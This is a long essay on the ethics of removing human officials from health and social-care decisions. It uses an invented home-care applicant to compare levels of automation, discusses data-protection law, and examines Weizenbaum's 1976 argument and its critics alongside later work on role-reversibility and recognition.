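# Should a Human Decide? The Ethics of Removing People from Decisions about Health and Social Care

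## What it means to take a person out of a decision

An automated decision is one whose outcome a computer program determines. The program may apply rules that people wrote or a model derived from records of earlier cases. Public agencies use such programs to decide who qualifies for a benefit, how much care an older or disabled person receives and which unemployed people get extra help. Insurers use them to score claims. Officials and clinicians once made most of these decisions themselves, and many still do, with a computer involved. The ethical dispute is about how far an institution may go in removing people from these decisions. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, argued in a 1976 book that computers should not do some tasks, however well they perform them. The opposing argument is that people who need care or money have a claim to the best available decision, whether a person or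 a computer makes it.

An institution can remove a person from a decision by degrees, and people who argue about doing so often have different degrees in mind. An invented case helps to distinguish these degrees.

### One applicant, five arrangements

Irene Dale is 82 and lives alone. Since a fall in March, she dresses slowly and no longer trusts herself on the stairs. She can cook a simple meal if someone brings the shopping, but the neighbour who has done that for years is moving away next month. Irene applies to her local authority for home care, which comes at fixed levels, such as seven or twelve hours a week.

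In the oldest arrangement, a single official decides, subject to eligibility rules, a budget and a manager. She visits, asks questions, looks at the stairs, hears about the neighbour and awards twelve hours of care. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, that bureaucracies have traditionally made many of the high-stakes decisions that software now makes, and that formal procedures arose partly to curb the whims of individual officials. The official still has discretion, which is the freedom to choose among the outcomes the rules permit.

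Suppose the authority then buys a program that advises the official. She makes the same visit and types Irene's answers into a form, and the program suggests seven hours. She must still decide how many hours to award. She can weigh the suggestion against the neighbour's departure, which the form had no field for, and award twelve. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) makes the same distinction between an algorithm's output, which is a category or a score, and the decision a person usually makes after consulting it. For example, a doctor might order more screening because a program has classed a tumour as malignant.

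The authority could instead let the seven hours take effect unless the official intervenes. Human override is her power to replace the computer's outcome before it takes effect. She still sees the same number and can reach the same result, but the default is now the computer's outcome. Agreeing with the program takes no work, while disagreeing may take a written justification and a manager's signature, so an official with thirty visits that week has good reason to accept the number.

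A fourth arrangement is human review on request. A letter tells Irene that she will get seven hours a week, and a person checks the result only if she complains. The burden is on her to realise that the letter could be wrong, work out why and write back, and she gets seven hours a week while she waits. The reviewer may never have met her.

Last, the authority can make the program's result final, so that no one in the office can change it. Irene could perhaps sue over the scheme, or apply again when her health gets worse, but nobody will review whether seven hours was right for her this time.

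In the last three arrangements, the computer "decides" only in the sense that the program's output becomes the outcome without anybody having to adopt it.

### Who gathers the facts, who chooses and who answers

An official may visit Irene at home in all five arrangements, including the last. She can ask the same questions with the same tact and type in the answers, yet have no say over the hours. Australia has assessed older people for home care in roughly this way since November 2025. A trained assessor collects the information but, as Liao reports in the Aged Care Guide, cannot change the funding level that an algorithm then assigns.

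A decision involves gathering the facts, choosing the outcome, and answering for it by giving reasons, correcting mistakes and taking the blame. An official who decided alone filled more or less all of these roles. Automation can remove the person from one role and leave people in the others. If Irene fills in a web form herself, for instance, no official gathers the facts, but one may later read every word and choose freely.

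The official who gathers the facts still has some power, because her choice between "some difficulty" and "much difficulty" with stairs can change the result. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a chapter on automation in social services, describes how welfare software in Ontario replaced caseworkers as the authoritative decision-makers, and how the caseworkers regained much of their discretion through complicated workarounds. Irene's official might do the same and shade an answer to reach twelve hours. But this is a poor substitute for authority, because she has to misdescribe Irene to help her, and the file will then contain a false fact and no reason for the award.

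The duty to answer for a decision is the most easily lost. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan write that software often disperses accountability because the decision seems to come from no one. If Irene phones to ask why she got seven hours, the official might truthfully say that she only entered the answers, the software firm that it coded the policy it received, and the policy team that it never saw Irene's file.

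Lawyers call an automated decision "solely automated" when no person has real influence on the outcome, even if someone is present. The European Union's data-protection regulation uses the phrase "based solely on automated processing", which could be read as covering only decisions made with nobody present. The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, reject that reading. Under the guidelines, an employee who routinely applies computer-generated profiles without any actual influence on the result does not count as human involvement. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Both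 tests depend on who chooses the outcome, so a person who only collects the facts does not meet them.

The same office can therefore produce both sorts of decision. *Meaningful human involvement*, by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator, describes a hiring manager who weighs the score, profile and responses of the candidate who gets the job, but rejects another with a click because an automated process produced a low score. Only the successful candidate got a human decision, though the same manager handled both. Institutions are not always candid about this, or perhaps not always aware of it. *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, a post on the legal blog Inside Privacy, reports the ICO's finding that many employers described their recruitment tools as decision support when there was often no meaningful human involvement.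 The same could happen to Irene. If her official accepts every suggestion on the screen, the computer is deciding rather than advising, even though the rules have not changed.

### Written rules and statistical predictions

The program in Irene's case could work in two ways. A rules-based algorithm applies rules that people wrote down. It might give two points for difficulty with stairs and three for difficulty with dressing, add up the points and award twelve hours to anyone with fifteen or more. Irene has thirteen, and anyone with the table of points could check that sum by hand.

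A statistical prediction is an estimate about a person computed from data on other people. The authority would pick something to predict, perhaps whether an applicant will enter a nursing home within a year, and a computer would search the records of past applicants for the features that went with that outcome. The computer would also calculate the weight of each feature from those records, so no committee would set it. Many such models, as Scantamburlo and colleagues explain, work in two steps: the program computes a score and then compares it with a cut-off. If Irene's score is 0.31 and the cut-off is 0.35, she gets seven hours. Lowering the cut-off to 0.30 would give her twelve. It would also give extra hours to more of the people who were heading for a nursing home, and to more people who would have managed without them. Somebody has to choose between missing people in the first group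 and giving unneeded hours to people in the second, and the data alone can't determine that choice. The error rates found in testing apply to new applicants only if those applicants resemble the people in the test.

The model may also predict a human decision. It could learn from officials' past awards what an official would probably have given Irene. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan treat this as a separate form of automation with its own problem, which is that the model can copy the officials' bad habits and still use criteria that no official would accept. Their example is an essay-grading program that rewards sophisticated vocabulary. Its grades may match teachers' marks quite well even though it doesn't check whether an essay makes sense.

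Written rules and predictions differ much more in where their criteria come from than in the machinery used to apply them. An authority could print a rule learned from data as a one-page table and have officials apply it by hand. Written rules can also displace human judgment without a computer. According to *The Automated Welfare State*, Australia's invalid pension once required applicants to show an actual 85 per cent incapacity for work. In the 1990s, reformers replaced this individual assessment with minimum scores on impairment tables, which left officials very little to judge. Together with related changes, this significantly reduced the number of people who qualified.

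The moral question therefore arises for ordinary rule-based programs as well as for machine learning. A programmer who turns policy into code may make errors, or may settle an ambiguity that the policymakers never noticed and so make policy without any authority to do so. The finished program can use only the facts for which it has a field. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite an American system for deciding who gets a state-funded caregiver, in which one field asked about foot problems. An assessor entered that one person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. Irene's form similarly has no field for her neighbour, a fact that would change any sensible official's mind.

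Choosing what to predict is a further difficulty. The same chapter discusses a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of a program that selected patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. The program underestimated how much Black patients would benefit, because the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. An accurate forecast of costs can therefore be a bad guide to need. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, conclude that people should regard decisions of this type as illegitimate unless the developer can show how the system avoids a set of recurring flaws.

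Written rules have risks too. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, whose work Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan also describe, found that American housing authorities ranked veterans above households with especially high rent burdens, although helping those households seems closer to the basic aim of housing assistance. The authorities rarely stated their reasons. When a committee has to name what it wants to predict, others can at least see its aim and dispute it.

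Programs of the same type can also differ in who makes the decision, even if their statistics are similar. Several countries use statistical profiling to estimate which jobseekers risk long-term unemployment. *The Automated Welfare State* reports that caseworkers in Australia have had little scope to override the result, while those in Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia have the final say.

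### What makes a decision consequential

Few people would object if a computer chose the time of the official's visit. A consequential decision is one that substantially changes a person's health, income, liberty or care, as the choice between seven hours and twelve does for Irene.

Legislators tend to define the decisions they regulate by subject. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which imposes duties on developers from 1 January 2027, covers decisions about access to health care, insurance and public benefits, among other fields. It exempts low-stakes matters such as routine scheduling and administrative routing, unless they materially influence who gets the service. That condition matters because routing can determine whether someone gets help. If the software puts Irene at the bottom of the list for an assessment and she goes through the winter without help, her placement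 was a consequential decision, even if the office calls it routing.

The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party instead asked whether a decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances, have a prolonged or permanent impact or, at the extreme, lead to exclusion or discrimination. Its examples of decisions within the rule included those about entitlement to social benefits and access to health services. It also observed that processing with little impact on most people may significantly affect vulnerable adults. This seems right for care, since losing an hour's help a week could leave Irene with an empty fridge but would only be a nuisance to a man whose son lives downstairs.

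Whether a decision is consequential is separate from whether it is automated, and the laws combine the two criteria differently. Colorado's definitions cover a program that only recommends or ranks, if its output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor in it. The European rule on solely automated decisions would not cover the same program if the official really weighed its advice.

### Four positions

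The disagreement over which arrangement Irene's authority should adopt is between four positions. The first is that a human must decide because the institution owes Irene a decision by someone who can understand her situation and answer to her, even if a program would have reached the same result. The second is that a human must decide because cases differ, and a form drawn up beforehand can't cover every circumstance that matters, such as a neighbour moving away. The third is that the better decider should decide, so if a program matches hours to need more accurately than officials do, keeping officials in charge deprives applicants of care they should have had. The fourth is that a machine may decide if a person can intervene, so the program handles ordinary applications and Irene can still reach somebody with the power to change the result.

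## Weizenbaum's argument that some tasks should not be given to computers

Joseph Weizenbaum spent years automating other people's work before he argued that some tasks should not be given to computers. At General Electric in the 1950s, he helped develop a system that processed paper cheques for the Bank of America, and in 1963 he joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Berry (2023) recounts in *The Limits of Computation* that Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA there, a program that held typed conversations in English. He published a description of it in 1966.

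ELIZA's best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking. The program scanned each sentence for keywords and used a rule attached to the highest-ranked one to turn the sentence into a reply. "Everybody" ranked above "I", for example, because Weizenbaum reasoned that people who complain about everybody usually have someone particular in mind, so the program could reply with a question about who it was. He chose therapy because a therapist can plausibly seem to know almost nothing about the world, which suited a program that had no knowledge of it.

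People who typed to DOCTOR soon confided in it as if it were a person, which startled Weizenbaum, and the wider response astounded him. *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979), a review of Weizenbaum's book, reports that admirers hailed ELIZA as the foundation of an electronic psychotherapy that could reach far more patients than the scarce professionals could. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist who also wrote programs, seriously proposed that computers should provide therapy. Weizenbaum had picked the therapist's role because it let him leave out all knowledge of the world. *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) grew out of his effort to understand how anyone could see a future for such programs in treating patients.

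### The argument in five steps

The book is discursive, and Weizenbaum never set out his argument as a proof. Put in order, its steps are roughly these:

1. A computer can decide, because deciding means deriving a result from given facts by given rules.
2. Choosing is different from deciding. A person who chooses also settles what matters, and that takes judgment.
3. Judgment draws on a human life, with a body, needs and relationships. A computer comes by its knowledge in some other way.
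4. Where a task calls for such judgment, a computer's grounds are therefore ones that no person should accept, even when its answer is correct.
5. The limits on computers are therefore limits on what people ought to use them for, whatever the machines are able to do.

Weizenbaum called deriving a result by formal steps "calculation". *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes a passage in which he wrote that the word "judgment" doesn't fit a computer's decisions, because they come solely from "a logical process which could have only one outcome". The points table in Irene Dale's case works like this, because her thirteen points can only produce seven hours. People can calculate too. Weizenbaum borrowed the contrast partly from the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who complained that government policymakers "did not judge; they calculated".

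Angus gives a homely example of what calculation leaves out. A teacher tells a child that nobody can add apples and oranges, which is true until someone counts them all as pieces of fruit. Arithmetic can't settle whether to count them that way. Somebody at Irene's authority made the same sort of choice when they combined trouble with stairs and trouble with dressing into one total and set how much each would count. This supports Weizenbaum's claim that there is "all the difference between deciding and choosing", but it supports less than he wanted. It shows that somebody has to exercise judgment somewhere, and a committee that draws up the table once, for all applicants, would satisfy that. It doesn't settle whether a person must judge Irene's own case.

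Weizenbaum explains most clearly why he ties judgment to a human life in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), his reply to a hostile reviewer. He argued that a computer's socialisation, meaning how it acquires knowledge from experience of the world, must differ from a human being's. Its intelligence must therefore remain alien to human intelligence across "a certain range of human affairs". A judge who sentences a mother to a year in prison can draw on the experience of having been a child, or of having missed one. A computer could have the same facts about the family, and far more studies of how separation affects children, but it would lack that experience.

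On page 227 of the book, Weizenbaum applied this argument to judges and psychiatrists. He wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and can also flip coins in more sophisticated ways than the most patient human being. He thought people ought not to give them such tasks. He allowed that computers might even get some cases right, though "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

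Weizenbaum's argument relies heavily on the comparison with a coin toss, which isn't a fair one. If a judge acquits an innocent man by tossing a coin, the verdict is right, but the man can still complain that it had nothing to do with him or his case. A defendant can't make that complaint about a sentencing program, because the program does respond to facts about him. Weizenbaum must have meant, more subtly, that the program sorts the facts without grasping what they mean to the person they describe, and that this is a defect in the decision even if it doesn't change the result. That may be true, but it is a claim about what people owe one another, and he asserted it more than he argued for it.

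On pages 268 to 270 of his book, Weizenbaum described two classes of computer application that he rejected. *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) quotes the key phrases. Weizenbaum called the first class obscene. It included work that represented "an attack on life itself", such as coupling an animal's brain to a computer, and any project that would substitute a computer for a human function involving "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", such as Colby's proposal. The second class consisted of applications with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects". Weizenbaum was especially worried about speech recognition, which he expected governments to use for eavesdropping.

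Weizenbaum's prohibition on substituting a computer for respect, understanding and love is the important one for decisions about care, but it is unclear how far it reaches. If Irene's official only matches hours to needs, a computer that does the matching displaces none of these things. But if the official's visit is also when the authority listens to Irene and takes her seriously, the computer may displace at least two of them. Weizenbaum offered no test for telling such cases apart. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, John McCarthy (1976), the Stanford computer scientist he was answering, asked for a definition of obscenity and wanted to know how a graduate student could be sure of not committing it.

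### A permanent bar or a conditional one

On page 227, Weizenbaum makes two claims that would conflict if computers could be made wise. The words "always and necessarily" suggest that no computer should ever sit as a judge. But he also wrote that because "we do not now have any ways of making computers wise", people ought not *now* to give them tasks that demand wisdom.

If the prohibition is permanent, it rests on the difference between a computer's history and a human being's, so better performance would not remove it. Weizenbaum had already allowed for such improvement. He saw no way to set an upper limit on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain, and he thought it wrong to argue from present ignorance that computers could never do something. On this argument, a program that agreed with the best psychiatrists in every case would still give its correct answers on unacceptable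 grounds.

The change in where computers get their knowledge is a greater challenge to the permanent bar. ELIZA contained a short script, but the model behind ChatGPT, as Berry notes, learned from real conversations, texts and articles. It has therefore been shaped by an enormous record of people describing illness, grief and dependence, which makes it less alien than ELIZA was. A defender of the bar can answer that reading about bereavement is different from losing a husband, and that some of what people know from living never gets into words. Berry himself still regards ChatGPT's output as a computed decision and not an exercise of human judgment. The defender's answer is consistent, but if nothing a machine does could count as evidence that it understands, then the bar no longer depends on anything anyone could find out about machines, and its defenders have to explain why a human history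 matters so much in itself.

The conditional bar is easier to defend but more vulnerable to progress in computing. It would no longer apply, or would at least lose its stated reason, if someone found a way to make computers wise. It would be better evidence of wisdom than an examination score if a program asked Irene an open question, learned that her neighbour was moving away, gave this more weight than her score on dressing, and passed the case to someone else when necessary. One can test for these abilities. As programs acquire more of them, anyone who relies on the conditional bar has to name the kind of wisdom that is still missing, and there may be fewer kinds left to name.

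Weizenbaum didn't keep the question of whether a computer can do a task separate from whether it should. Angus's fuller quotation of page 227 includes Weizenbaum's remark that these matters "cannot be settled by asking questions beginning with 'can'". Yet the reason Weizenbaum gave next was that people could not yet make a computer wise. The best way to fix the argument is to treat ability as necessary but not sufficient. Nobody should give a task that demands wisdom to a computer that lacks it, and even a wise computer might be the wrong judge if a defendant has a claim to judgment by another human being. Only the first of these claims depends on the state of technology. The second needs an argument from what people owe one another, which the book only begins to make.

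Short accounts of the book tend to leave out the word "now". According to Just Tech's summary, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum held that computers should never make important decisions because they will always lack compassion and wisdom. His passage on judges and psychiatrists begins by saying that computers can make such decisions, though a cruder version of his argument has him say they cannot. He denied that their decisions could have a human basis. Lecture notes from the University of St Andrews, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, correctly report that he attacked the use of artificial intelligence in some situations, not its possibility.

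### What the critics of 1976 disputed

The misreading began when the book came out. In a draft review circulated by email in the spring of 1976, McCarthy listed what he took to be its five main points, the first being that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans. In his reply of 16 April, Weizenbaum cited page 210 of the book to rebut this and wrote, "Nowhere do I limit the computer's 'reasoning power'." He said that McCarthy had misread his main point, which was that no single way of seeing the world, whether from computing, science, religion or politics, is enough to understand it. The only one of the five points he accepted without reservation was that there are tasks computers should not be programmed to do.

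The exchange was bad-tempered, but it usefully narrowed the dispute. McCarthy had traced some of the book's rhetoric and politics to the new left, and Weizenbaum compared this to calling people "pinko". But Weizenbaum agreed with McCarthy that a computer shouldn't do a task that nobody should do. Using a computer to bomb villages, for instance, is wrong because nobody should bomb villages. Therapy was a cleaner test because both men thought that human beings should sometimes practise it, so any objection to a computer therapist had to be about the computer.

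#### Does understanding people require a human life?

Two days later, McCarthy disputed the claim that a computer's different experience would prevent it from understanding people. He gave the counter-example of people who are deaf, blind and unable to speak. They overcome these handicaps, he wrote, and develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. If people can reach an ordinary understanding of human affairs with such limited access to the world, a computer's different experience need not prevent it from doing so.

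This is a good objection to a theory that ties understanding to sight and hearing, but Weizenbaum's theory was broader. A deaf-blind child gets hungry, feels pain, depends on her parents and wants their company, so she shares most of the life that he thought judgment comes from. The example shows that people can do without some of the usual inputs, but it is weak evidence about a mind that has never needed anything.

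Ten years later, in another online exchange, McCarthy (1986) replied to Weizenbaum again. *Reply to Weizenbaum* set no limit on how well people might come to understand humans and put that understanding into a program. McCarthy suggested that a program might even learn by experiment how humans operate and know more about them than they know about themselves, just as humans know more about viruses, dogs and apes than these know about themselves. He called this only an opinion and didn't think the problem was ready to be worked on. The comparison partly concedes Weizenbaum's point. A vet may know far more than a dog about the dog's kidneys, but this knowledge, though extremely useful, is knowledge of the animal from outside. Weizenbaum feared that people would come to think of themselves as things known in that way.

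Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, saw some merit in the worry but gave a different reason for it. In notes emailed to McCarthy on 19 March 1976, Kuipers (1976) predicted an enormous cultural gulf between people and any intelligent computer. He thought social scientists could say a good deal about how much common culture a psychiatrist needs to share with a patient, or a judge with the people in court. A computer would lack that culture, so it would be unsuitable for these roles "as a technical judgment, rather than as a moral judgment". On this view, a computer judge resembles a judge from a distant country who gets cases wrong by misreading what people mean by their silences and excuses. That is a sound reason not to use computers as judges while the gulf lasts, but it doesn't apply to the case that interested Weizenbaum, in which the computer gets the answer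 right.

Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist, disliked much of the book but gave Weizenbaum's claim about human life its most sympathetic hearing. In a review he emailed to McCarthy, Lederberg (1976) accused Weizenbaum of obscurantism about the brain and of repeatedly asserting a personal faith. He nevertheless found one "persuasive kernel" in the book. He wrote that compassion and judgment need the lifelong experience of having been human, or "in a word, of having shared love". He thought it unlikely and undesirable that machines would have this experience, and concluded that many realms would remain uniquely human.

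Lederberg wrote that people must make equally sure that the human beings they trust for ethical leadership deserve that trust on the same grounds, a point that defenders of human decisions often leave out. An official who has lived a human life won't necessarily draw on it. The official in Irene's case might be 26, in good health and behind with her visits, with little idea of what it is like to be afraid of the stairs. The accounts of McCarthy and Kuipers don't refute Weizenbaum's premise as a claim about where judgment comes from, but the premise can't establish that any particular person has judgment or has used it in a given case.

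#### Can a correct answer have the wrong grounds?

McCarthy asked what objection there could be to computer therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, but harms the patient and, he thought, the surgeon. Surgeons have to put some psychological distance between themselves and a patient in order to cut, and after many years some of them come to see everyone, including themselves, as an object. He feared that computer therapy would necessarily lead patients to see themselves as objects too, and he could not accept that such patients had got better in any sense.

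McCarthy replied that this was a poor use of the word "cure". If lobotomy destroys essential parts of the personality, then it doesn't cure people, and there is no need to say that it cures them but does too much harm. Once the harm to a patient's self-image counts as part of the outcome, Weizenbaum is objecting to a bad result rather than to a good result with bad grounds, and people can check results. In his challenge to a public debate, McCarthy asked whether it was immoral to try to write a program for psychiatric treatment, assuming medicine's usual precautions in testing for efficacy and side effects. He had no candidate program to support, didn't think anyone was close to having one, and considered the work premature until scientists understood mental processes better.

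In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, a revised version of his notice, Lederberg raised two questions that he thought deserved more analysis. The first was whether ELIZA's users really mistook it for a sympathetic person, or whether many of them found the dialogue useful while knowing perfectly well that they were talking to themselves. The second was whether anyone could show by experiment that such therapy worked and was worth its cost. He was sceptical but refused to dismiss it conclusively. He observed that the patient must do most of the work in therapy, and that a machine might help with this work in much the same way as a book does.

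This reply succeeds against the claim that computer therapy *necessarily* makes patients think of themselves as objects. Researchers could test that claim in trials of present-day therapy programs by asking patients how they see themselves before and after. Weizenbaum also believed that machine therapy would spread an image of what it means to be human that would seriously harm human culture. A clinical trial would not detect this change, because it could affect people who had never used the program and could happen slowly while every patient reported feeling better. Nobody in 1976 had evidence for or against this belief, and Weizenbaum admitted that one might disagree with it.

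Without these appeals to harm, the premise that a correct answer can rest on unacceptable grounds is the weakest in the argument when it is applied to every task that calls for judgment. It is most convincing where the grounds are part of what a person wants. Someone who is grieving wants a friend's sympathy, and a perfectly worded message will disappoint her if she finds out that the friend feels nothing. A patient may want something similar from a therapist. Irene wants some of this from the official who visits her, but she also wants twelve hours of help, and those hours are worth the same to her whatever produced them.

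#### Whole persons, and managers who can say no

Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, made the most effort to identify Weizenbaum's argument, which he reduced to two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever in human experience no language can describe. The conclusion is that it is wrong to have computers deal with human affairs.

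He found the first premise hard to apply. People sometimes want to be anonymous, as when they vote. The same is true, up to a point, when they apply for public benefits. An applicant with no charm and a criminal record might prefer a points table that ignores both to an official who considers him as a whole person and dislikes him. Weizenbaum had said that an individual is dehumanised whenever someone treats him as less than a whole person, but "whenever" is too strong. A more modest claim would be that an institution shouldn't ignore the parts of a person's life that are relevant to its decision. That still counts against a form with no field for Irene's neighbour, but it allows anonymous voting.

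Buchanan also noted that, taken to extremes, the argument would make even the worst human decision-maker better qualified than the best program anyone could write. He thought it more credible that programs are dangerous in the hands of poor managers. He said the book suggests, though only obliquely, that a competent manager understands the basis of a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override the program. A program becomes less dangerous in anyone's hands if it can show its line of reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. Kuipers similarly argued that it must be "emphatically clear" that a human is responsible for anything a machine does, until somebody knows what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility.

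This practical proposal would let computers do many of the tasks from which Weizenbaum wanted to exclude them. But he had already given a reason to doubt that managers would meet the standard. In a passage that Berry quotes, he observed that systems meant to "help" people analyse and decide had long since outgrown their users' understanding and become indispensable. In 1972 he had warned that no human was any longer responsible for "what the machine says", which left people with no basis for challenging it. McCarthy was less worried. He wrote in 1986 that if someone did trust an expert system too much, the error would be "rudely corrected", like all similar errors of overconfidence. Their disagreement here was about institutions more than machines. An error gets corrected quickly if the people it harms can make themselves heard, which is hard for an 82-year-old with a letter that reads "seven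 hours".

Weizenbaum's claim that limits on computers are matters of "ought" held up better in the exchange than the rest of his argument. McCarthy's medical precautions presuppose it, since somebody has to decide which side effects to count and how much harm a benefit can justify. Kuipers himself wrote that prescriptions rest on values and don't follow from descriptive data alone. But calling a question ethical doesn't answer it, and Buchanan made his sharpest criticism on this point. Weizenbaum asked his readers to say no when an inner voice told them that something was wrong, and he wondered why the obligation not to treat life as an object should need explaining. Buchanan replied that nobody knows what another person's conscience tells him, so hearing that he has consulted it is little comfort. Scientists who give no reasons for stopping or continuing their work can't expect informed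 decisions from the public or from legislators.

An official who awarded Irene seven hours because of an inner voice would be open to the same criticism. Weizenbaum took that criticism seriously. In September 1976, as Stanford prepared to print the reviews together, Weizenbaum (1976) told Buchanan that his review was "sufficiently deep" to deserve a carefully written answer after considerable thought. But he said he would not find the time, and he let the memorandum go ahead without an answer.

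## Respect, reasons and responsibility: why a human should decide

Weizenbaum believed that a person could have a complaint about a correct decision because of how a machine had reached it, but he never quite explained what the complaint was. Later writers have tried to explain it by appealing to equality between the person who makes a decision and the person who lives with it, the respect an institution owes an applicant, the reasons behind a decision, or the need for somebody to answer for it. Better software would not resolve these concerns, because none of them depends on the machine making mistakes. Not everyone accepts them, and the legal scholar Aziz Huq rejects a general right to a human decision.

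A fair test needs a case in which the answer is right whoever gives it. Arthur Bell, who is 79, applies to the same authority as Irene Dale. His wife died last winter. His new hip works well, and he can wash, dress, cook and climb the stairs without help, but he would like somebody to come in on weekday mornings because the house is so quiet. The authority funds help only for people who can't do these things for themselves, and it doesn't have enough money even for them, so anyone who knew all the facts would refuse him.

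In one version of the story, an official visits Arthur, hears about his hip and the quiet house, thinks it over and refuses him. In the other, Arthur fills in a web form with a field for every relevant fact, and a program refuses him within minutes. He gets no hours of care either way, so if he has a grievance against the program's decision that he wouldn't have against the official's, it can't be about accuracy.

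### Judges who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) defend human judgment on the basis of democratic equality. They find the usual defense, that people catch errors machines miss, plausible today but expect it to lose its force as technology improves. In a democracy, they argue, people who make decisions should be open to the impact of those decisions themselves, so that the two parties could, in a meaningful sense, change places, which they call role-reversibility. A computer fails this test because nothing it decides about a defendant could ever happen to it, so they suggest that the legal system will not be ready for robot judges until it has robot defendants.

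Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. Twelve citizens decide the fate of another, and any of them could later be a defendant. They claim that this explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons for keeping it, though not that juries were created for this reason. Knowing that she could be in the defendant's place is supposed to change how a juror judges him. A favourable review on Jotwell, where law professors recommend new work, contrasted the argument with many legal scholars' view that automation and standardisation are ideals the law should pursue.

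In one respect, the argument fits home care better than crime, because most officials who live long enough will need help, whereas most jurors will never face trial. The official who refuses Arthur is therefore applying a rule that may one day be applied to her. An official with a generous pension and three daughters nearby, though, may never depend on the scheme, however old she gets. She could probably still change places with Arthur in "a meaningful sense", but the looser that sense becomes, the less the thought of it will steady her judgment.

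Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, raises a deeper objection. Role-reversibility may be necessary when humans judge, but it is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. Arthur's case suggests how. Officials who knew that they would never need care could be harsh without suffering for it themselves. A program has no comfort to protect and keeps none of the money it saves. The councillors who bought it could still be selfish, but they will grow old under the same scheme. Arthur could then change places with the people who made the rules, though not with the program that applied them.

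Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, defend a stricter view. They call their reason for human judgment deontic, meaning that it concerns what people owe each other and doesn't depend on results, so it would hold even if machines became superior in every utilitarian sense. They argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy is both central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. This argument has some force, because a judge who shows mercy gives something she doesn't have to give. A programmer could make a computer shorten the sentence of every defendant with small children, but a defendant who met that condition would be entitled to the reduction.

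But mercy is a weaker reason in Arthur's case than in a criminal court. A merciful judge gives up part of a punishment that the state was entitled to impose, and usually nobody else loses anything. An official who gave Arthur two hours of care a week out of mercy would be taking them from someone who can't get out of bed. The argument is stronger when the authority is claiming something from a person, such as an overpaid benefit, because it can waive its own claim. When it refuses care, role-reversibility gives Arthur good grounds to insist that the people who set the threshold be subject to it themselves, but much weaker grounds to insist that one of them apply it to him.

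### Recognising the applicant

Arthur might object more simply that nobody at the authority ever had him in mind. Political philosophers use the word "recognition" for treating someone as a person with a standing and an outlook of his own. Georgia van Toorn, an Australian researcher, calls the failure to do so in automated assessment "algorithmic misrecognition". The argument assumes that an institution deciding about someone's care owes him both a correct result and an attempt to understand his life as he lives it. It also assumes that using a program which only turns him into scores is not such an attempt. If both assumptions are true, the institution wrongs him even when the scores lead to the right answer.

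Disabled people in Australia raised concerns of this kind when the government proposed and trialled algorithmic assessments for the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for their support. They worried that the tools would be insensitive to individual lives and would reduce disability to a score for how well a body functions. The first worry is partly about accuracy, because a tool that ignores a broken lift will recommend the wrong support. A better tool could take the lift into account, but the worry about reducing disability to a score would remain. A woman who runs a choir and can't get up the steps of the hall may resent even an accurate score, because it describes her only as a list of things her body can't do.

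Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, also include respect for human agency among the purposes of giving reasons in law. Someone who receives reasons can weigh and criticise them. They quote the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who says that coercion without reasons "denies our moral agency and our political standing". They argue that reasons may matter even more where no appeal is possible, as with a supreme court's ruling, because the losing party can still dispute them in public. So respect doesn't depend on Arthur having any chance of changing the outcome. This must be true if the argument is to apply to a correct refusal.

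Lederberg's warning about which human beings to trust applies here too, because a hurried official may recognise nobody. She may spend the visit looking at her tablet and tick "independent" before Arthur has finished his sentence. He is then no better understood than if he had filled in the form. One reply is that she was at least able to understand him, so he can reproach her for not trying, as he could not reproach a web form. That is true but little comfort, because it makes her visit valuable mainly as grounds for complaint. A better reply is that an authority which owes applicants recognition has to employ human officials and give them enough time for it.

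Recognition may not require that the official decide, either. Suppose the authority lets the program refuse Arthur but sends a visitor who can't change his hours of care. She stays for an hour, explains the refusal and tells him about a lunch club on Tuesdays. She gives him nearly everything that a deciding official would have given him, because nothing he could truthfully have said would have changed the decision. A critic could object that listening is only good manners if it can't change anything. That would be right in Irene's case, since her neighbour's departure ought to change her award.

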